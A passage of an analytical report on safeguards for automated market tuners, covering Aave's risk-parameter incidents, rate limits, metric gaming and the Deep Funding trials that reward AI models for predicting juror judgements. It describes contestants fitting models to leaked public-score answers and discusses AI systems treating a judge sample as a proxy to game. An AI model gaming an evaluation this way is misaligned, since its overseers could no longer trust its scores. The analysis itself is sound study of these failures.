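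Chaos Labs' programs have sent no updates since 8 April. Manual changes now need signatures from both Aave Labs and LlamaRisk, which replaced BGD Labs and Chaos Labs as signers. LlamaRisk had earlier suggested a three-member group in which any two could approve a change, according to its *Monthly Community Update*. Under the arrangement Aave adopted, either signer can block a change. When a forum member asked what would happen if the two disagreed about something urgent, LlamaRisk replied that it would make the recommendations and Aave Labs would review them for technical and security problems.

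This restores a second reviewer, but one of the two is Aave Labs, the protocol's own developer. Before the change, another forum member had argued that Aave Labs should stay out of risk management so that the people who build the protocol don't also judge its risks.

People also had to update the old references. In April, LlamaRisk proposed refreshing 21 of them through a vote of token holders, and the new values were not limited to 3% steps. It also recommended cutting the permitted yearly growth of one dollar-linked token from 50% to 11.17%.

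In May, token holders voted almost unanimously to renew LlamaRisk's contract for 3 million of Aave's dollar-linked tokens and 5,000 AAVE over a year (LlamaRisk, 2026). The plan includes new programs for interest rates, borrowing limits and the price cap. Unlike Chaos Labs' programs, these are to belong to the DAO, and outsiders should be able to verify which code has run. In late August, TokenLogic was still posting its recommended WETH rate cut on the forum for the risk stewards to carry out.

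## Limits on the tuner and how well they are supported

Most of the safeguards proposed after the two Aave incidents restrict what the tuner can do to a live market without changing its method. A range sets the lowest and highest values a parameter may take, and a rate limit caps how far and how often the parameter may change.

### How far and how fast

A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also slows changes that are needed. Aave let its program change slope2 by at most 4 percentage points every 8 hours. If a fault began pushing slope2 up from 8% and someone stopped the program 20 hours later, slope2 would have reached 20% in three changes. In a real shortage, the same rise would also need three changes, with the third coming 16 hours after the first. An operator could allow faster moves in the safer direction, but people may not agree which direction that is. In a lending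 pool, a high slope2 endangers leveraged borrowers, and a low one can leave depositors unable to withdraw.

A rate limit doesn't stop slow drift either. Ten increases of 3% compound to 34%, so keeping a parameter within firm bounds also requires a fixed range. Ranges have good theoretical support. In the bonus model, any rate below twice the best one left the parties better off than no bonus. In the self-adjusting interest curve, a ceiling on the adaptive term limited what a manipulator could gain. The drawback is that the operator can't follow the market when the best value lies outside the range.

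Limits can also do harm when they apply to only one of several linked parameters. In March 2026, Aave's contract limited the update to one parameter but accepted the update to a linked one in full, which produced a price cap below the market price. Interest curves have a similar weakness. Chaos Labs' manual change to the kink in February roughly halved the WETH borrow rate, and a limit on slope2 could not have prevented that. It is safer to limit the number participants face, which for interest curves is the borrow rate at current utilisation, and to reject the whole update if any part breaks a rule.

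An operator may also treat a limit as a target. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a cap on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could. A cap on a ride-hailing company's commission could have the same result, because a tuner that maximises the company's margin would tend to push commissions up to the cap.

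### Checks before a value takes effect

Before an update goes live, a program can apply it to a copy of the system and check the result against a few conditions. In a lending protocol, one condition might be that an update to the settings never exposes a sound loan to liquidation. This catches plain errors if somebody thought of the right condition. Such a run would have exposed the March error, but Chaos Labs' own tests did not cover the combination that failed. Each check also takes time, and a badly chosen condition can block an update needed in a crisis.

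Simulating how people will respond is much harder. In DeepMind's experiments, simulated players were useful when they imitated people and misleading when they only maximised their earnings. Neither kind tried to influence a later version of the rule, so these results don't show that simulation can detect manipulation of a tuner.

Before launch, a reviewer can also ask, as LlamaRisk recommended after the March error, what would happen if the tuner set the worst value its limits allow. The answer is the same whatever the reason for that value, so the review covers manipulation and proxy divergence as well as bugs. For example, if the limits let the tuner cut WETH's slope2 to 3%, the managers have to decide in advance whether they would accept a borrow rate that can't rise above about 5.4% at that setting, even with an empty pool.

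The work grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters have 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, and twenty have more than a million. The worst combination may also lie between these extremes. Manheim describes a related exercise called pre-gaming, in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. He warns that people often do this poorly, and he cautions against preventing each trick by dictating exact methods, because this can stop people from finding better ways to reach the goal.

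### Publishing the settings and the code

Publication lets outsiders check the operator as well as the program. Outsiders could reconstruct Aave's March error from published numbers, but without the February settings they still can't tell whether the interest-rate program had a bug.

Someone competent also has to read what the operator publishes and have the power to act on it. The contract behind the March error was public, but LlamaRisk still missed the problem.

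Publication also makes gaming easier. In the Kenyan experiment, revealing the formula made both rules perform worse, though the rule trained to anticipate manipulation worsened less. An operator can reduce this harm by choosing what to reveal. Outsiders can learn a lot about whose interests the tuner serves from its objective, its limits and a log of manual changes, and publishing these helps a manipulator less than publishing the exact weights would.

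When a company tunes a market for its own benefit, publication may help participants complain or leave. The disclosure order against Google could work this way, but the order alone doesn't show that prices will fall.

### AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a different kind of control in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People set the objective and judge a sample of cases. Competing AI systems propose answers for all the cases, and the systems whose answers best match the judges' earn rewards. According to *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, a post by the online arbitration project Kleros, Buterin had described a similar arrangement in November 2024 as "distilled human judgement". The post argues that people find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to write a formula for one in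 advance.

*distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by an organiser of the first trials, explains the idea with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and time for only 100. Several programs grade all 1,000, and the grades from the program that best matches the teacher's 100 are used for the rest. The programs aren't told which assignments the teacher will grade. If they were, a program could win by doing well on those 100 and guessing the other 900.

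The sample has to be large enough to show which program is more accurate. Suppose program A's grades are off by 8 points on average and program B's by 10, and the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 10 points across assignments. If the teacher grades *n* assignments chosen at random, the measured average difference has a standard error of about 10 ÷ √*n*.

| Assignments the teacher grades | Chance that the better program wins |
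|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 98% |

A modest sample is therefore enough to choose between two programs. With 30 programs, luck would account for more of the winner's score, as it does for the revenue of the reserve price that looks best out of a hundred. The teacher would have to grade new assignments to find out how good the winner really is.

### A trial with grants

People in the Ethereum community have tried this under the name Deep Funding. The parameters are the shares of a grant fund that go to open-source projects Ethereum relies on. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable and by what factor.

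The organisers' report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, describes a trial in late 2025 in which jurors made about 700 comparisons between 45 code repositories. Model builders submitted 30 entries to a contest to predict the jurors' answers, and the winning model's predictions determined how the money was divided. In a parallel market, traders bet more than $10,000 on the same answers.

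Five of the ten traders the organisers subsidised made a profit and three had only minor losses, which the organisers call good news. These results are weak evidence of accurate predictions, because the organisers also put about $44,000 into the market so that people could trade and got back about $38,000, leaving about $6,000 for traders to win. The report doesn't check whether the market's final shares were closer to the jurors' answers than its starting shares.

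The jurors' answers were also noisy. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for collecting them, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. The median factor they gave was 5, but the shares that best fitted all the answers implied a median of only 1.8.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), by a volunteer on the project, gives a more favourable picture of 611 early comparisons. When two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same project 89% of the time if the projects came from a varied list, and 63% if they came from a list of Ethereum's core software. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The 63% comes from 60 pairs, so it is only about two standard errors above chance.

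A single extreme answer can greatly change the projects' shares. Suppose jurors say that project A is worth twice as much as B, B three times as much as C, and A six times as much as C. The shares are then 60%, 30% and 10%. If a juror instead says that A is worth 999 times as much as C, a least-squares fit on the logarithms of the factors gives 91%, 8% and 0.5%.

Niemerg reports a similar case. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity about 25% of the funding.

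*Deep Funding*, the proposal for the betting market by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, uses a formula that gives less weight to outliers. But David Gasquez, who took part in the trial, writes in his notes, also titled *Deep Funding*, that a pilot with this formula gave one repository 30%, which jurors thought unreasonable. The formula that combines the answers is therefore another parameter that somebody has to choose.

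### When the judges become the target

AI systems rewarded for matching the judges' answers will treat those answers as the goal, so the sample becomes a new proxy. Yeung and colleagues show how this works in the betting market. If traders know how jurors tend to err, then

market price = true share + jurors' expected bias

If a project deserves 10% but traders expect jurors to give it 14%, the traders will push its price to 14%. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading. This would help against individual jurors' quirks, but not against a bias that nearly all jurors share, such as a preference for famous projects.

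Jurors' answers alone can't reveal such a bias. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread where contestants explain their methods, a contestant called Anas measured how central each repository was in the software dependency network. Centrality had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jurors' weights, and Anas concluded that it was the wrong signal. That may be correct, or jurors may undervalue less visible software.

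AI can also influence the judges, in which case a system that wins by predicting their answers is partly predicting another AI. Deep Funding followed the trial with a $350,000 round, in which Niemerg's app showed jurors an AI's description of each project and its recommended answer. For the software that each project relies on, the app filled in AI-generated weights and asked the project's maintainers to correct them. Niemerg says this made the task much easier and the AI usually identified the most important items. But Anas, a contestant, treated the pre-filled weights as the best guide to what jurors would say, and another contestant's model got about 60% of its predictive gain from the order those weights implied.

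The same contest shows what can happen when competitors know the sample. The public score covered only 3 of 83 repositories, and about a week before the deadline the organisers released the jurors' weights for those three. A contestant called Ash cut a model's error from 0.36 to 0.0753 by writing new prompts based on the released answers. Another, Anas, used the answers directly and reduced the error almost to zero. A good public score therefore no longer showed that a model would do well on the other 80 repositories. The organisers kept other judgements back for the final ranking, so the wrong model did not necessarily win.

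Good judgements are also hard to collect. Niemerg launched the new app in December 2025 with publicity from Buterin, but after about three months only around 20 jurors had finished the process. He recommends that every project have someone do so before it receives money. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also have a stake in the answers.

Judging samples still has an advantage over a fixed measure, because judges can penalise a trick that nobody anticipated. In the bonus model, one audit of true value was enough to find the best rate, but the Deep Funding trial tested only whether models and traders could predict jurors' judgments. Gasquez wants a test that could show whether the method is better than the alternatives. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* suggests comparing it with a very simple one, an expert who assigns the weights on a Sunday morning.

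### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim discusses several ways to design measures that are hard to exploit. He supports them with arguments and examples from schools and workplaces rather than controlled tests.

One option is to keep the measure secret, so that people who want the reward have to pursue the goal as they understand it. But every reward gives them a clue about the measure, and insiders may reveal the rest. Secrecy therefore works best for a measure that is used once and then changed, like an exam paper, and less well for a tuner that pays people every week.

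Using several measures makes gaming harder and includes outcomes that a single measure would omit. But it doesn't prevent gaming if the same trick works on every measure. For instance, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test.

An operator can also choose the measure at random after people have acted. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two measures will pay $1 per unit. Honest work that raises both by one unit still earns $1, but a trick that inflates only one of them by a unit earns 50 cents on average. With the effort costs of the bonus model, people would use that trick half as much as if they knew its measure would count. Paying for the average of the two measures would have the same effect on people who don't mind risk, but with a coin flip the operator might need to collect only one. However, people may think it unfair for luck to decide their pay.

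Another option is to announce the list of measures in advance but choose their weights after seeing the results, leaving out any that people have clearly gamed. This delays the reward and lets whoever chooses the weights show favouritism. Manheim suggests explaining the process openly and giving the choice to someone not directly involved.

Secrecy conflicts with accountability. A driver can't show that a hidden pay formula contains an error. Google used unannounced changes to raise advertisers' prices. Manheim argues that public authorities have a greater duty than private businesses to be fair and resist corruption, which is a reason against secret rules for taxes or Medicare payments.

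An operator can reduce the conflict by showing the settings to an outside auditor. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the settings now and the settings themselves some months later, so anyone can check that they match. But participants who lost money because of an error would not be able to discover it until the settings were published.

### The case for rules that do not learn

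A fixed rule removes one reason to manipulate the data, since today's bids can't lower tomorrow's reserve price. People can plan around a stable rule, and reviewers only need to check it once. The gains from learning can also be small. In DeepMind's voting study, the learned rule only narrowly beat the best simple one.

A moderately outdated parameter may also do less harm than one might expect. For the seller with one buyer whose values are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, the best reserve is 0.5 when the maximum is 1. The table shows what happens if the maximum changes and the seller keeps that reserve.

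| Buyer's maximum value | Best possible revenue | Revenue with reserve fixed at 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.313 | 0.300 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 6% |
| 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 100% |

A seller that learns from a patient buyer who halves every bid loses 50% in all four cases. Against that buyer, the fixed reserve does much better unless demand collapses.

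The last row shows why people can't leave a parameter unchanged forever. Parameters can become badly outdated, as Aave's price caps and Medicare's payment formula did. The committees that revise them can be slow and are open to capture, because the people they pay or charge can lobby them, as insurers can lobby CMS.

The organisers of Deep Funding complain that grant committees concentrate control and can't handle large numbers of applicants or frequent payments. Yeung and colleagues say that existing neutral funding systems also have trouble with scale. In one round, an analytics dashboard received as much money as a group representing all of Ethereum's main client software. But Deep Funding still relies on a committee of three people, including one of the organisers, to decide which jurors' answers count, and the organisers acknowledge that this gives them significant power.

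A parameter that a committee revises is not really fixed, since participants can influence its next value. A better compromise is a rule that adjusts to data participants can't easily change. For example, tax brackets can rise with inflation, and an auction can set each bidder's reserve price from other people's bids.

If no such data exist, the choice depends on who supplies the tuner's data and how fast conditions change. A fixed value with scheduled reviews looks safer when a few large participants supply most of the data, as in an auction with two advertisers. A tuner confined to a narrow range is probably better when there are thousands of small participants and conditions change by the hour.

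### Which safeguard helps with which failure

The table gives the main kind of support for each pairing. "Theory" means a model or worked argument supports it, "experiment" means researchers observed the effect on people in a controlled test, and "incident" means a real failure showed how the safeguard could help or fall short. Every entry in the operator column is "none", partly because an operator whose own goal causes the harm usually also controls the safeguards.

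| Safeguard | Proxy divergence | Manipulation by participants | Operator's goal harms others | Error in the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and rate limits | Theory | Theory | None | Incident (mixed) |
| Simulation before each update | Experiment (short games) | None | None | Incident |
| Review of the worst allowed value | Theory | Theory | None | Incident |
| Publishing settings and code | Incident | Experiment (makes it worse) | None | Incident |
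| Judging a sample of cases | Theory | Theory | None | None |
| Secret measures | None | Experiment (one week) | None | None |
| Several measures | Theory | Theory | None | None |
| Measures or weights chosen afterwards | None | Theory | None | None |
| Training that anticipates manipulation | None | Experiment | None | None |
| Fixed rules | None | Theory | None | None |
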